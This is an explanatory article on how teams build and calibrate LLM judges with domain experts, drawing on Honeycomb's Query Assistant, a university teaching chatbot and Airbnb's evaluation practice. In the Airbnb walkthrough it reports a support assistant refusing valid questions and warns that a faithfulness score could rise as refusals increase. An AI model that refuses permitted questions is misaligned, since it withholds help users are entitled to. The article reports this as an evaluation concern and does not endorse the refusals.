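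Attune was compared with a method that automatically rewrites the scoring prompt, and both were given the same information. With no feedback, Attune matched the clinicians' exact score for 60% of the simulated casualties, compared with 36% for the prompt. With written triage rules, the figures were 86% and 78%, but the rules had been mapped onto Attune's criteria by hand, and the prompt got no such help. On student essays, Attune matched only 18% of the graders' scores without feedback. That rose to 61% when it was given the number of essays at each score, so it had probably ranked the essays fairly well but put the cutoffs between scores in different places than the graders did.

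Attune's users also ran into one of EvalGen's old problems. They could accept or delete a generated criterion but not edit its definition. One participant, who was scoring essays, spent part of the session working out what the criterion "Number of Relevant Examples" meant. Several people deleted criteria and added them back in their own words.

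## One expert's written critiques as a judge prompt: Honeycomb's Query Assistant

A thumbs-down in EvalGen marks an output as bad without giving the reason. Hamel Husain, a machine-learning consultant, has the expert write the reason, then puts that text into the judge's prompt. He calls this critique shadowing in his October 2024 guide, *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*. His main example is Query Assistant, a feature of Honeycomb, whose software shows engineers what their running systems are doing. Engineers normally query the data in Honeycomb's own query language, but Query Assistant writes the query from a plain-language request. The company built it in early 2023, mostly for new users.

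### Queries that run and queries that are good

Honeycomb found that it couldn't predict the variety of things people would type, so the team worked from failures in live use. Phillip Carter, a product manager who helped build the feature, described this on the podcast o11ycast (*Ep. #79, AI and Otel*). At first the team measured only whether a query would run. Carter grouped the requests by error and output, and within about three minutes could see what kinds of things were going wrong.

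One common fault was a count of distinct values that named two columns, when Honeycomb allows only one. The team fixed this in code by keeping the first non-text column. It also logged each fix to see whether the fault happened often enough to justify changing the prompt.

But a query can run and still answer the request poorly, and code can't easily detect that. Husain and Carter needed a way to identify these poor queries when they explored fine-tuning a model for the feature (training it further on examples of the task). Carter could tell a good query from a bad one, so they set out to build a judge that agreed with him.

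### Collecting the verdicts

Husain starts by choosing the one person, or at most two, whose judgement matters most to the product, such as a lawyer for a legal tool or the head of customer service for a support bot. He warns developers not to fill this role themselves unless they are the expert. At Honeycomb the expert was Carter.

The next step is to build a varied dataset. Husain lists the product's features, the situations it may have to handle and the kinds of people who use it, then collects requests that combine them. One situation might be a customer who asks where her order is when she has three on the way. If there are too few real requests, an LLM can write more, but the actual pipeline has to produce the replies. The requests also have to fit the pipeline's data. For example, a test of how a shop's assistant handles a missing order needs an order number that isn't in the shop's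 database. Husain starts with about 30 examples and adds more until he stops finding new kinds of failure.

The expert then marks each output pass or fail, depending on whether it achieved the desired outcome, and writes a critique detailed enough for a new employee to understand. Even a passing output can be criticized. In one of Husain's invented examples, an assistant passes because it cancels a flight as asked, but the expert writes that it should have asked for confirmation first.

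This reading usually turns up obvious faults. Husain fixes those before he builds a judge, so that the team doesn't spend effort getting it to detect faults that will soon be fixed. The expert then reviews the new outputs.

### From a critique to an example in the prompt

One user request was "show me slowest trace". In Honeycomb's data, a trace is the record of one request travelling through a customer's software. It consists of many timed events that share a trace ID. The assistant's query had one thing missing:

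| Part of the query | What the assistant wrote | What Carter's critique implies |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate | Longest duration | Longest duration |
| Group by | Nothing | Trace ID |
| Sort | Longest first | Longest first |
| Number of results | 1 | 1 |

The query runs and looks sensible. Carter failed it because, without the grouping, it shows the maximum duration over time and doesn't identify the slowest trace.

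Husain put worked examples in the judge's prompt, each containing a request, the query, Carter's critique and the verdict. The prompt begins with the model's role as an evaluator of Honeycomb queries, followed by a description of the query language and some guidelines. Next come three worked examples, one of a good query and two of bad ones. The prompt ends with the new request and query, and an instruction to write a critique before giving a verdict.

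The other bad example is a request for hourly counts, which the assistant answered with a query covering a single hour. Carter wanted the query to cover at least ten hours so that a pattern could show. A judge could hardly infer this from a description of the query language, because it is Carter's view of what users find helpful.

The label "bad" alone would not show whether the slowest-trace query had the wrong grouping, sorting or limit. Including the reason in the prompt gives the judge a chance of catching the same mistake when a user asks for the longest checkout. But the judge may also apply the reason too widely, for example by requiring grouping by trace for "What was the longest duration today?", which doesn't need it. Only comparing the judge's verdicts with Carter's on more queries would show whether it makes this error.

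Some experimental evidence supports using concrete examples written by people. In *ResearchRubrics*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had LLM judges grade AI-written research reports against criteria written by human experts. Adding a few short examples to each criterion raised the judges' agreement with people by one to three points on pass/fail grades. Having an LLM expand the criteria lowered agreement by about 20 points. The examples were not full critiques, so the result supports Husain's advice only indirectly.

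### Three rounds with Carter

Husain ran the judge on a set of queries and sent Carter a spreadsheet with its critiques and verdicts. Carter added his own, and Husain revised the prompt by hand. After three rounds, the judge and Carter agreed on more than 90% of the queries.

About half the queries in the set were failures, so a judge that passed everything would have agreed with Carter only about half the time. In *An LLM-as-Judge Won't Save The Product*, Yan recommends an even split of passes and failures.

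If failures were rare in daily use, more of the same judge's rejections would be wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 queries are bad and the judge correctly classifies 90% of the bad queries and 90% of the good ones. It rejects 45 bad queries and 95 good ones, so about two thirds of its rejections are mistakes.

Husain doesn't report how many queries the set contained or how agreement differed between good and bad ones. He also gives no agreement figure for queries held back until the prompt was finished. Because he had been revising the prompt to fit Carter's verdicts, the final score is probably somewhat inflated. The result also comes from one expert and one narrow task with short, structured outputs. Husain has seen the method fail on overly ambitious products, such as a chatbot meant to do anything a customer wants.

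Carter's standard changed too, a small instance of criteria drift. After reading the judge's reasoning, he realised that "I wasn't being consistent about how I judged certain edge cases". Husain counts this as a benefit of the method, and he is probably right, since a judge can't match an expert who decides similar cases differently. But some of the rise in agreement may have come from Carter adjusting his verdicts to match the judge's. He could see them when he wrote his own, and he could have dropped a sound objection after reading a persuasive critique. A team can guard against this by having the expert grade some outputs before seeing the judge's verdicts.

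### Held-out labels and narrower judges

Husain's later advice deals with most of these gaps. Husain, in *AI Evals*, a collection of answers dated September 2026 and drawn from the course he teaches with Shreya Shankar, recommends 100 to 200 labelled examples for each type of failure. The team divides them into three groups:

- 10–20% may appear in the prompt as worked examples.
- 40–45% are for development. The team compares verdicts on these and revises the prompt.
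- 40–45% stay untouched until the end, for one final test.

Husain and Shankar want 30 to 50 passes and 30 to 50 fails in each of the two larger groups. That takes at least 134 labels, so 100 is not enough. Even with the full number, the judge's true catch rate remains considerably uncertain. If the judge catches 36 of 40 bad outputs in the final test, the 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 77% to 96%.

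They also replace raw agreement with the true positive rate (TPR) and true negative rate (TNR) as measures of a judge's accuracy. They advise giving a judge only the parts of the record it needs, because irrelevant material can make its verdicts worse.

The largest change is in the order of work. In 2024 Husain built one judge for overall success and then studied the failures it found. He and Shankar now study the failures first and build a separate judge for each type of failure that needs one. They say the most common mistake is asking one judge to catch too many kinds of error. Honeycomb's judge was broad by that standard, because its single verdict covered grouping, time ranges and everything else that makes a query good.

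### Deciding what to check

In error analysis, a person first reads traces (here, records of the assistant's runs) and notes what went wrong. Husain and Shankar advise noting the first failure in each trace, since later ones often follow from it, and leaving its technical cause until afterward. The person then groups the notes by type and counts the failures of each type. Social scientists call these two stages open coding and axial coding. Husain and Shankar recommend reading at least 30 traces unaided and reviewing at least 100 in all. After the unaided reading, an AI agent can search for similar cases, which the person accepts or rejects, until new traces stop adding or changing types.

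The best example in Husain's writing is Nurture Boss, which makes an assistant for apartment leasing. In *A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products*, he says the company's team built a simple viewer with space for notes beside each conversation. After a few dozen conversations, the team saw that the assistant failed 66% of the time on dates such as "two weeks from now". Generic scores for helpfulness or coherence would probably not have revealed this problem.

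The kind of failure then determines the remedy:

| What the reading shows | Remedy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The output has a fault that software can repair | Repair it in code | Honeycomb's two-column counts |
| Nobody told the model what was wanted | Change the pipeline's prompt | Replies are too long, but no instruction asked for short ones |
| A definite rule separates right from wrong | Add a code assertion | The leasing assistant offers a date in the wrong year |
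| The failure persists and takes judgement to recognise | Build a specialised judge | An assistant should have handed the customer to a person |

Teams prioritize failures by frequency and harm. A judge needs at least 100 labels and regular upkeep, so Husain and Shankar reserve judges for problems a team expects to work on repeatedly. In September 2026, Husain tried a tool for Claude that recommended an evaluator for call transfers, and he objected that nobody could yet know whether the evaluator was worth building. He accepts that an agent can help find problems, but he wants teams to use error analysis to decide which ones deserve attention.

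### Pass or fail, or a scale?

Husain objects to 1-to-5 scales mostly for practical reasons. Nobody knows what to do about a 3, and two people may mean different things by it. He and Shankar add that graders pick middle scores to avoid hard decisions, and that detecting a change in average scores takes more examples. A forced choice makes the expert work out what matters. Husain and Shankar base these claims on consulting and teaching, and offer no experiment to support them.

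However, a pass/fail verdict loses information. In Husain's own sample verdicts, the assistant that cancels a flight without confirmation passes, while another fails for requesting an account number before securely verifying the customer's identity. The critiques call each flaw a "critical oversight", so a reader who saw only the labels would miss how close the two cases are.

Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, treats each verdict as a hidden score compared with a cutoff. If every score moves closer to the cutoff without crossing it, no verdict changes. Cole constructed 14 such shifts using grades of mathematics and science answers. None of the 14 changed the pass/fail verdicts, but all were visible after adding a third grade for "partially met". Cole studied judges that supply rewards for training a model, and the study had no human graders, but a product team can lose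 information in the same way. If a new version of Query Assistant stopped producing nonsense and began producing queries that lacked only the grouping, the pass rate wouldn't change.

Some outputs are also ambiguous. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue that a forced yes or no hides cases where a rater finds both answers reasonable. They suggest adding a "maybe" option or letting raters select every reasonable answer. When they compared five commercial models as judges of toxic comments, the judge they selected with the usual validation method performed 34% worse than the one they selected with a method that allowed for ambiguity.

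Several experiments bear on the choice, but none settles it:

- Sharma and colleagues compared their judges' grades with those of nine experts. With two grades, agreement was 0.72 to 0.76 on macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for the separate grades. With three it was 0.53 to 0.57. They made the two-grade version by counting "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied". Random guessing scores about 0.50 with two equally common grades and 0.33 with three, so part of the gap comes simply from having fewer grades to match.
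- *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) reports that collapsing the grades 0, 0.5 and 1 into two produced a ranking of judges almost unrelated to the original (a rank correlation of 0.03), and it recommends keeping all three. But the conversion counted every 0.5 as correct, which rewarded judges for hedging. A team that counted 0.5 as a fail wouldn't have that problem.
- Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six models score the same 150 items on three scales. People and models agreed best on 0 to 5 and worst on 0 to 10, with 0 to 100 in between. There was no pass/fail condition.
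- *RubricsTree* (2026) replaced overall scores for health assistants with many yes-or-no criteria. Agreement with experts rose from 0.291 to 0.876 on an intraclass correlation, where 1 is perfect. The criteria changed along with the scale, so the scale can't take all the credit.

Husain and Shankar answer the objection about partial credit by splitting a criterion into separate checks. A team can check for each of five expected facts and report that four were present, instead of rating accuracy from 1 to 5. The slowest-trace query would pass on its calculation and fail on its grouping. Separate checks seem the best default when a criterion divides cleanly. They work less well for qualities such as tone, where a middle grade may be worth having. A team can merge three grades into two later, but it can't recover the middle grade from a pass or fail.

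However, changing the scale won't make a lenient judge strict. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test on university-level mathematical proofs, judges that were too generous with partial credit were still too generous when they had to give a strict pass or fail. They often described a serious flaw in a proof and then passed the proof anyway. Honeycomb's judge also wrote its critique before its verdict, so a team using that design should check whether the verdicts follow from the critiques.

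### One expert or several?

Husain and Shankar recommend that most small and medium-sized companies give one expert the final say, a role they call "benevolent dictator". This avoids conflicting labels and long arguments, and gives the judge a single standard to match. They suspect that a product is trying to do too much if its team thinks it needs five experts to assess one interaction. They make exceptions for large organisations that span several fields or cultures.

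One person's labels can't show where another competent person would disagree. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) examined human ratings in three benchmarks and found that, on every criterion, raters failed to reach high consensus on more than a third of the items. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), even three communication experts sometimes differed for good reasons, though they mostly agreed. The study therefore compares the models' agreement with the experts to the experts' agreement with each other, instead of treating the experts' labels as the truth. Carter graded alone, so Honeycomb has no such comparison. If a second expert would have agreed with him on 85% of the queries, a judge that agreed with him on more than 90% had partly learned his personal habits.

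How much this matters depends on what the expert is deciding. A second expert might catch a mistake Carter made about whether a query identifies the slowest trace, since that is a matter of fact. But a company can reasonably let one person decide whether an hourly chart should cover at least ten hours, which is closer to a product decision. That person still needs some contact with users. Query Assistant was for newcomers, whereas Carter knew the product well. He doubted that newcomers could recognise an ideal query, but they could still have told him whether a result helped. Medicine has less room for personal preference, and *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) used several physicians' ratings to reduce dependence on any one physician.

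A team can leave decisions to one expert and still get a second opinion where it is most useful. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), a study of labelling texts, agreement between experts fell from 93% to 60% on texts where LLMs disagreed with one another. A team can therefore run several models over its outputs and send the cases where they disagree to a second expert. When several people grade, Husain and Shankar advise them to label the same examples independently, discuss the differences, add a rule or example to the rubric and relabel the affected cases. If the graders still disagree after revising the rubric, Husain and Shankar have one domain expert decide and record the reason. Other teams settle criteria in group workshops.

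## Workshops with teaching consultants: a university chatbot

InstructAI is a chatbot that advises university teachers on matters such as how to engage a quiet class. Its developers worked at a private university in the US. Unlike Honeycomb, they had no expert on their own team, so they relied on consultants from the university's teaching centre, who give lecturers confidential advice about their courses.

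*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 weeks of the team's work, from June to August 2025. Szymanski joined as a working member, attended the daily meetings, read the team's messages and logged 70.8 hours of observation. The researchers also interviewed all three developers, the teaching scholar who set the project's goals, and several of the experts. They collected rubric drafts, annotated chatbot replies and the scores from the LLM judge.

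This kind of study is good at showing why a team made its choices. But this one covers a single team at one university, and it ended before the chatbot went into use. It also gives no figures for agreement between the judge and the experts, so it can't show whether the workshops improved the judge.

Heavy use of experts is common. For *Results-Actionability Gap*, Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who build products on LLMs. Fifteen described going back to experts throughout development, and 13 described workshops or similar sessions to agree on what to evaluate and how.

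### From recorded consultations to 1,000 synthetic dialogues

The team wanted examples of good consultations to fine-tune a model and to use as a reference when evaluating it. They considered recording the centre's daily consultations but decided against it, because recording would have required the lecturers' consent and might have made people more guarded or kept them away.

It then staged four conversations between an expert and people with teaching experience. The transcripts needed a lot of cleaning because they were full of hesitations and short filler replies. People also talk to a consultant differently from how they type to a chatbot.

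In the third attempt, the developers reversed the roles by building a simulator in which a model played a lecturer with a problem and the expert typed the advice. Eighteen experts, paid by the hour, used it on their own schedule and produced over 130 dialogues. To check the simulator, the team had an LLM judge grade the simulated lecturer's questions on criteria written by a team member, including the breadth of the lecturer's concerns. The grades ranged from good to excellent, but an expert who used the simulator complained that the lecturer's problems kept repeating. A judge that reads one dialogue at a time can't detect repetition across dialogues, which may explain the difference.

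The developers considered the 130 dialogues useful for evaluation but too few and too similar for fine-tuning, so they generated 1,000 synthetic ones in the same style. They had no time to check the synthetic dialogues directly, so they assessed only the replies of the model trained on them.

This shortcut is hard to defend, because even a small check would have been very informative. If one in ten of the synthetic dialogues contained bad advice, an expert reading 50 at random would have about a 99.5% chance of finding some. The synthetic dialogues also imitate the same 130 dialogues that the team had intended as its reference, so the fine-tuned model would have an unfair advantage in any comparison with those references.

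*Synthetic Data for Evaluation*, by Santillán Cooper, Ashktorab and colleagues, reports that practitioners raised a related worry about circularity, where a model is judged by criteria that came from the model itself. InstructAI avoided the worst of this because experts helped write its criteria.

### Three workshops of 90 minutes

The developers wrote the first draft of the criteria themselves, from online guidance on good teaching consultations. They found the result too generic. The project manager guessed that it would rate six out of ten, and that experts could raise it to nine. Asking experts to write criteria on their own seemed unlikely to work, so the team held three workshops, each with two paid experts. It deliberately mixed consultants, education researchers and professors with classroom experience. Each workshop had four steps:

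1. The developers explained the project and how an LLM judge would apply the criteria.
2. The experts read the draft criteria, discussed them and edited them in a shared document.
3. They looked at chatbot replies next to the judge's ratings and considered whether the criteria captured what mattered.
4. They chatted with InstructAI themselves to see whether the revised criteria suited real use.

The criteria became more descriptive, especially the guiding questions about what the judge should look for. In the third step, the experts found ratings they disagreed with and tried to fix them by clarifying the wording, adjusting the numerical scales or adding context. Szymanski and colleagues say these edits stayed small because nobody could rerun the judge during the session. The experts couldn't see whether rewording a criterion changed the scores, so they had little reason to try larger changes.

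That is plausible, though the format probably contributed too. The experts saw a finished draft before writing anything of their own, which makes it easier to correct sentences than to notice what is missing. Ninety minutes is also short for people new to the task. One expert called the process "a bit intense" and would have liked to see the criteria beforehand, to connect them with experience from work.

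The experts also kept confusing grading the chatbot with revising the judge's criteria. One said it was hard to remember that "the LLM was evaluating the chatbot, and we were evaluating the criteria". Suppose InstructAI recommends group work without asking how large the class is. An expert grading the chatbot would call this a bad reply. An expert revising the criteria would notice that the judge rated it highly because the criterion only asks for "relevant" suggestions, and would add that the chatbot should first find out about the class. Only revising the criteria improves the judge, but grading the reply comes more naturally to people whose job is to advise lecturers.

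According to Szymanski and colleagues, the experts began to understand the judge's role when they saw sample scores with its explanations. They saw these in the third step, after they had edited the criteria. A team running a similar workshop could start by showing the experts one scored reply and have them edit the criteria afterward.

### Developers take over the grading

The team then asked experts to rate whole conversations against the new criteria, so that it could compare their ratings with the judge's. Each expert had to read the conversation, decide which criteria applied, and give a rating and a reason. This proved too tedious, so the developers took over the rating. After the workshops, they felt they had a reasonable idea of how the experts would grade. They tried different prompts for the judge until its rankings came closer to the experts' and their own.

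This partly defeated the purpose of the workshops. The project manager had wanted experts because, as they put it, "We are not experts in this domain". After three workshops, a developer can probably recognise a reply that ignores the question, but advice that sounds sensible and fails in a real classroom is much harder to spot. A judge tuned to developers' grades may miss it too. The developers could have tested themselves by grading conversations the experts had already rated, without seeing those ratings first.

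To reduce their workload, consultants could also pass or fail one reply on one criterion, or read only the conversations on which a developer and the judge disagreed. The second option would miss mistakes that the developer and the judge both make, so consultants should also read a few random conversations.

The judge's scores were also unstable. The technical lead found that they might be consistent at a temperature of zero, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output, but could change when anything was added to the prompt. A team that has changed its judge's prompt since last week therefore can't compare this week's scores with last week's. To compare two versions of the chatbot, it has to score both with the same judge prompt.

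### When almost every score is perfect

The developers also used the judge to compare their fine-tuned model with a standard GPT model, looking for criteria on which the two scored differently. If most of the scores on a criterion were perfect, they concluded that it might not be important and tried another.

This makes some sense for choosing between two models, since a criterion that both always meet can't show which is better. But a perfect score may also mean that the judge is too lenient, or that the failure is too rare to have occurred in the sample. The team can check for leniency by giving the judge a reply that an expert has deliberately spoiled.

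Deleting a criterion is a mistake even if the chatbot really does meet it every time. Anthropic distinguishes capability tests, which should start with a low pass rate and give the team something to improve, from regression tests, which should pass nearly every time. Once a product does well on a capability test, the test can "graduate" to the regression suite, where a falling score is a sign that something has broken. A criterion such as "never suggests criticising a student in front of the class" might still be worth checking after every round of fine-tuning, even if the chatbot has met it every time for months.

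A team that searches for criteria that separate the models can also find differences that are due to chance. Suppose the two models are equally good and each criterion has a 5% chance of showing a difference by luck. A team that tries 20 independent criteria then has a 64% chance of finding at least one difference. The team can guard against this by checking any difference it finds on new conversations.

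When scores on a criterion repeatedly showed a weakness, the InstructAI developers adjusted the fine-tuning or the prompt. Many of the practitioners whom van der Maden and colleagues interviewed couldn't act on their results this way because they couldn't tell whether a failure came from the prompt, the document search or the model. One partly solved this by tying every test to a specific requirement, so that a failed test at least showed which requirement the product had missed.

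### Tools that show what an edit does

One of the InstructAI experts asked for a way to change a criterion and immediately see how the judge's ratings changed, which the workshops lacked. Several research tools offer this. In *EvalAssist* (2025), Ashktorab, Daly and colleagues at IBM describe one that more than 700 of the company's staff had used. The user writes a criterion, pastes in some outputs and enters the verdict they expect for each. EvalAssist then runs the judge and shows where its verdicts differ from the user's, with the judge's explanation. The user can edit the criterion and try again before running it on a large dataset.

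Some of its users wrote criteria that fitted a single example too closely. Other criteria were so vague that the judge had to interpret the key terms. Live editing could easily encourage overly narrow criteria, because the quickest way to correct a wrong verdict is to describe that particular output in the criterion. Keeping back a few graded outputs for testing, as Husain and Shankar advise for judge prompts, would expose this narrowness.

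Writing the initial criteria can also be difficult. In *MetricMate*, Gebreegziabher, Chiang and colleagues asked six people, four of them software engineers, to write criteria for a hospital intake chatbot. They could pick out bad replies but struggled to explain what was wrong with them. They also disagreed with each other. Two valued sympathetic small talk, while a third thought it wasted the patient's time. MetricMate therefore lets people sort outputs into groups first, then suggests criteria that might explain the grouping. *iRULER* (2026) describes a writing tool that gives users feedback on both the rubric and the text they are scoring.

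Immediate results can still be confusing if the tool changes too much at once. Chopra and colleagues saw this in the study that preceded Attune, where each user comment led to a rewritten prompt and a new score for every record. One participant wanted a local correction but got new scores for all the records. Another saw the distribution of scores change although the prompt was the same. In Attune, the chat assistant proposes a plan for the user to approve, and the tool then shows which scores changed. A legal expert in the later study said the plan made changes feel "predictable rather than completely random". Users can also grade a few records themselves and check whether each change brings the tool's scores closer to their own.

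*MultEval* (Chiang, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether live results would have helped InstructAI's experts. It presents a tool for groups, in which each member can test a reworded criterion in private, then propose it to the group with examples attached. The other members comment and vote, and an administrator accepts or rejects the proposal. Four teaching experts at the University of Notre Dame, who had already evaluated a teaching chatbot together, each spent ten minutes writing criteria alone, then used the tool for half an hour on 26 replies from GPT-4o.

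These experts could rerun the judge, but they did little systematic testing. They spent much of their time on wording, and one suspected that it "doesn't even make a difference for the actual application of the tool". Half an hour was too short to find out. Still, the session suggests that a rerun button wouldn't have been enough to produce bolder edits in the InstructAI workshops. Chiang and colleagues conclude that experts also need help to predict which edits matter. A facilitator could begin by showing one rewording that changes several verdicts and another that changes none. (The two studies share authors and possibly some participants, so they aren't fully independent.)

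The group also had trouble deciding who was in charge. The members first resisted appointing an administrator because "we're all equal", then chose one. Some expected this person to decide which criteria to include, but the administrator saw the role as clerical and accepted proposals without reviewing them. This did no harm among four colleagues who mostly agreed. In ten earlier interviews, some with people from other projects, Chiang and colleagues found that somebody usually had the final say. One interviewee described a team that had implemented only the criteria it thought the model could handle. A company that uses a group of experts, rather than a single expert as Honeycomb did, should therefore decide in advance who resolves disputes and whether developers may drop a criterion the experts asked for.

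### Fatigue, consent and ownership

The InstructAI experts took part for reasons including pay, curiosity about AI and the chance to shape a tool they might later recommend to lecturers. One joined as a self-described sceptic and thought the project was better for having a sceptic. But the work was tiring. One expert managed only two or three simulated conversations at a time, in 15 to 20 minute sittings, looked for unusual problems to stay interested, and suggested speaking instead of typing. Szymanski and colleagues add that short written replies leave out much of the reasoning behind the advice, and propose having experts think aloud or demonstrate a consultation.

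Some experts were also uneasy about how their knowledge would be used. "I'm giving it all my tips and tricks," said one, who joked about the simulator taking the consultants' jobs. Most doubted that a chatbot could replace them, partly because lecturers sometimes come to them in distress and need confidentiality. They were willing to help because they trusted their university, and said they would have been less comfortable contributing to a commercial product, so companies probably can't expect experts to be as willing.

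The team stayed within the approved uses of the data, but each expert's advice became harder to trace back to that expert at every stage as it moved from a simulated dialogue into synthetic copies and then into a fine-tuned model. Szymanski and colleagues recommend that consent forms state whether contributions will be used for training, evaluation or deployment. They also suggest agreements that limit use, for example to research or to one organisation, and credit beyond hourly pay, such as authorship or a share in the rights to the project's outputs. Experts should be able to regularly review synthetic examples made from their work.

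It would make sense to ask experts for separate consent to training and evaluation, because evaluation use is easier to undo. If an expert withdraws a criterion, the team can quickly delete it from the judge's prompt. But removing a dialogue's influence from a fine-tuned model generally means retraining the model without that dialogue or any synthetic dialogues copied from it.

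## Company-wide practice: evaluation at Airbnb

Airbnb, the holiday-rental company, uses LLMs in several products, including review highlights, customer support, and features that help guests and hosts communicate, whereas Honeycomb and InstructAI each had one product to test. In *Eval-driven development*, Girme, Miller and colleagues describe how Airbnb's engineers evaluate these products. Each product team can set its own criteria and process, while a central infrastructure team supplies tools and passes on what other teams have learned.

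Much of their advice resembles Husain and Shankar's, including reading about 100 outputs before building any tests and naming one person to settle disagreements.

### Three layers of checks

| Layer | What it catches |
|---|---|
| Code | Broken formats, empty or suspiciously long outputs, forbidden words |
| LLM judges | Problems with tone, coherence, relevance or faithfulness to the source documents |
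| People | Errors in high-stakes or creative work, and cases where the automated checks disagree |

The checks that take little compute run first, so the judges don't grade outputs that fail to load. People also supply the labels for calibrating the judges. Girme and colleagues tell teams to resolve any disagreement between their experts over a label before automating anything.

Whether a check belongs in the first or second layer depends partly on how well the team knows its subject. In *Eval Theatre*, an essay on a product-management blog, Steve (2026) describes how Teresa Torres tested an AI coach for people who interview customers. The coach sometimes suggested questions that were too general, such as asking about a typical morning. Torres knew that such questions nearly always contain words like "usually" or "typically", so she could detect them with a short piece of code instead of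 an LLM judge. The code caught almost everything a human reviewer caught.

For the second layer, Girme and colleagues prefer three to five well-calibrated judges, each checking one aspect of correctness, to 20 or 30 noisy ones. They give no data for these numbers, but arithmetic supports the preference. If each judge wrongly rejects 5% of good outputs, and the judges' mistakes are independent, about 19% of good outputs will fail at least one check with four judges. With 25 judges, about 72% will, and reviewers will soon stop taking failures seriously. Calibrating 25 judges would also take 2,500 to 5,000 labels, at Husain and Shankar's rate of 100 to 200 each. But if a product has ten serious kinds of failure that code can't detect, five single-purpose judges will leave half of them unchecked.

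### Taking a rubric apart

Girme and colleagues give "Is the provided explanation readable and up to our standards?" as an example of a question that won't work for an LLM judge, because people couldn't apply it consistently either. In their improved version, which grades short explanations of rental homes, a good explanation sounds like a friendly travel agent. They also list five types of error, and an explanation scores 1 if it has none of them and 0 if it has any. The last column below isn't part of the rubric.

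| Error type | What earns a 0 | Could code check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | Too formal, casual, salesy or robotic | No |
| Internal terms | Company vocabulary | Yes, given a list |
| Formatting | Quotation marks, bullets, fragments, or no full stop at the end | Mostly |
| Grammar | Articles missing or needlessly repeated | Not reliably |
| Complexity | Jargon, such as "aquatic recreation area" for a pool | Partly |

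Three scored examples follow. "Host mentions a pool and hot tub available near downtown" gets a 1. "The listing mentions a pool!" gets a 0 for an internal term and an exclamation mark, and "This domicile encompasses aquatic amenities" gets a 0 for its wording. The judge must list each error with its type and an explanation before giving the score. The team can count the error types to see whether tone or grammar needs work first.

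The examples define more of the standard than they appear to. The rubric forbids internal terms without naming any. Only the second example shows that "listing" is one, and the others are never identified. The first example also conflicts slightly with the rubric, which calls for articles where they sound natural, because the approved sentence begins with "Host" instead of "The host". A judge could therefore fail that sentence under the rule or pass similar ones based on the example.

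Girme and colleagues recommend one judge per dimension, but readability could arguably count as one dimension or five. If code checked the punctuation rules and a list of banned words, the judge would only have to assess tone, grammar and difficult wording. The published rubric is a simplified example, so Airbnb may already run those checks in code.

### A support assistant from prototype to release

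Girme and colleagues also follow one project from start to finish. They call it "a fictionalized and simplified version of a real use case", so its numbers illustrate the method and aren't results. The product is an assistant that answers questions about a travel platform's support policies. The team runs 100 questions through a prototype, reads every answer and finds four types of failure:

| Failure | Answers | Test the team adds |
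|---|---|---|
| Policy details that aren't in the source documents | 15 | A judge for faithfulness |
| Correct but too long | 8 | Length limits in code and a judge for conciseness |
| Refusal of a valid question | 5 | None mentioned |
| Broken JSON (a structured data format) | 3 | A check in code |

Without a test for refusals, the team might not notice if a later change raised the faithfulness score by making the assistant refuse more often. A refusal contains no invented claims, so a faithfulness judge would probably pass it.

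A product manager or other expert labels 60 answers, including failures, and the faithfulness judge agrees with the labels 78% of the time. The team reads the disagreements and finds that the judge has been failing accurate paraphrases. If the policy promises a full refund for cancelling 48 hours ahead, such a judge might reject "cancel two days before and you'll get all your money back". Agreement rises to 88% after the team revises the rubric and adds examples. The team then improves the document search, and faithfulness failures drop significantly. If it had improved the search first, the judge would still have been failing accurate paraphrases, which might have hidden some of the improvement.

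With 60 labels, the rise from 78% to 88% is about six more matching verdicts, and the 95% confidence interval for the higher figure runs from roughly 78% to 94%. If the 60 answers included all 15 unfaithful ones, a judge that passed everything would reach 75% agreement, so the agreement in the high 80s or 90s that Girme and colleagues ask for means little without separate rates for good and bad outputs. They insist on including bad examples and mention Cohen's kappa as an option.

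The team then extends the evaluation to 5,000 examples. When comparing versions, it changes one thing at a time: first the prompt, then the model, then how the company runs the model.

Even a calibrated judge may be too noisy to compare close versions. In *From weeks to a day*, another post by an Airbnb engineer, Saberidokht reports that the same judge's score on the same data moves by about 1% between runs, while the real differences between versions are often only 1% to 3%. Airbnb therefore stores every verdict and reuses it whenever the same output comes up again under the same judge settings. This removes a lot of the noise, because more than half of the outputs from competing versions were identical.

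Storing verdicts makes results repeatable, but if the judge's first verdict is wrong, the team will keep getting it. Saberidokht similarly rejects taking a majority vote over repeated runs because it returns the judge's usual verdict, which may be wrong. Neither Airbnb post publishes data showing whether this testing reduced the failures that guests and hosts encountered.

### Sampling live traffic

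After release, the team in the walkthrough samples 5% of live traffic every day, with identifying details removed. Code checks and LLM judges run on the sample, and people review whatever they flag. A product manager goes over the results each week, and new types of failure lead to new tests.

The chance that a 5% sample catches a rare failure depends on traffic. At 10,000 conversations a day, the sample contains 500, and a failure that affects one conversation in 1,000 has about a 39% chance of appearing in it on a given day and a 97% chance within a week. At 200 conversations a day, the chance within a week is about 7%, so a small product needs to sample a much larger share.

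A failure can also be in the sample without anyone noticing it, because reviewers see only flagged outputs and the existing tests mostly flag failures the team already knows about. Husain and Shankar therefore advise including some randomly chosen traces in every batch that people read. The rest of the batch can come from more targeted methods, such as picking examples from groups of similar traces, looking at unusually slow runs, or following up complaints. These methods find some problems faster, but they have gaps. For example, following up complaints misses problems that users don't report.

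*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) offers some of the production figures that Airbnb's account lacks. For one business agent, the study compared three ways of deciding whether the agent had completed its task, and checked each against independently reviewed human labels:

| Who decided | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 75.6% | 66.7% | 53.8% |
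| People alone | 67.9% | 51.3% | 73.1% |
| People and judge together | 82.1% | 71.4% | 76.9% |

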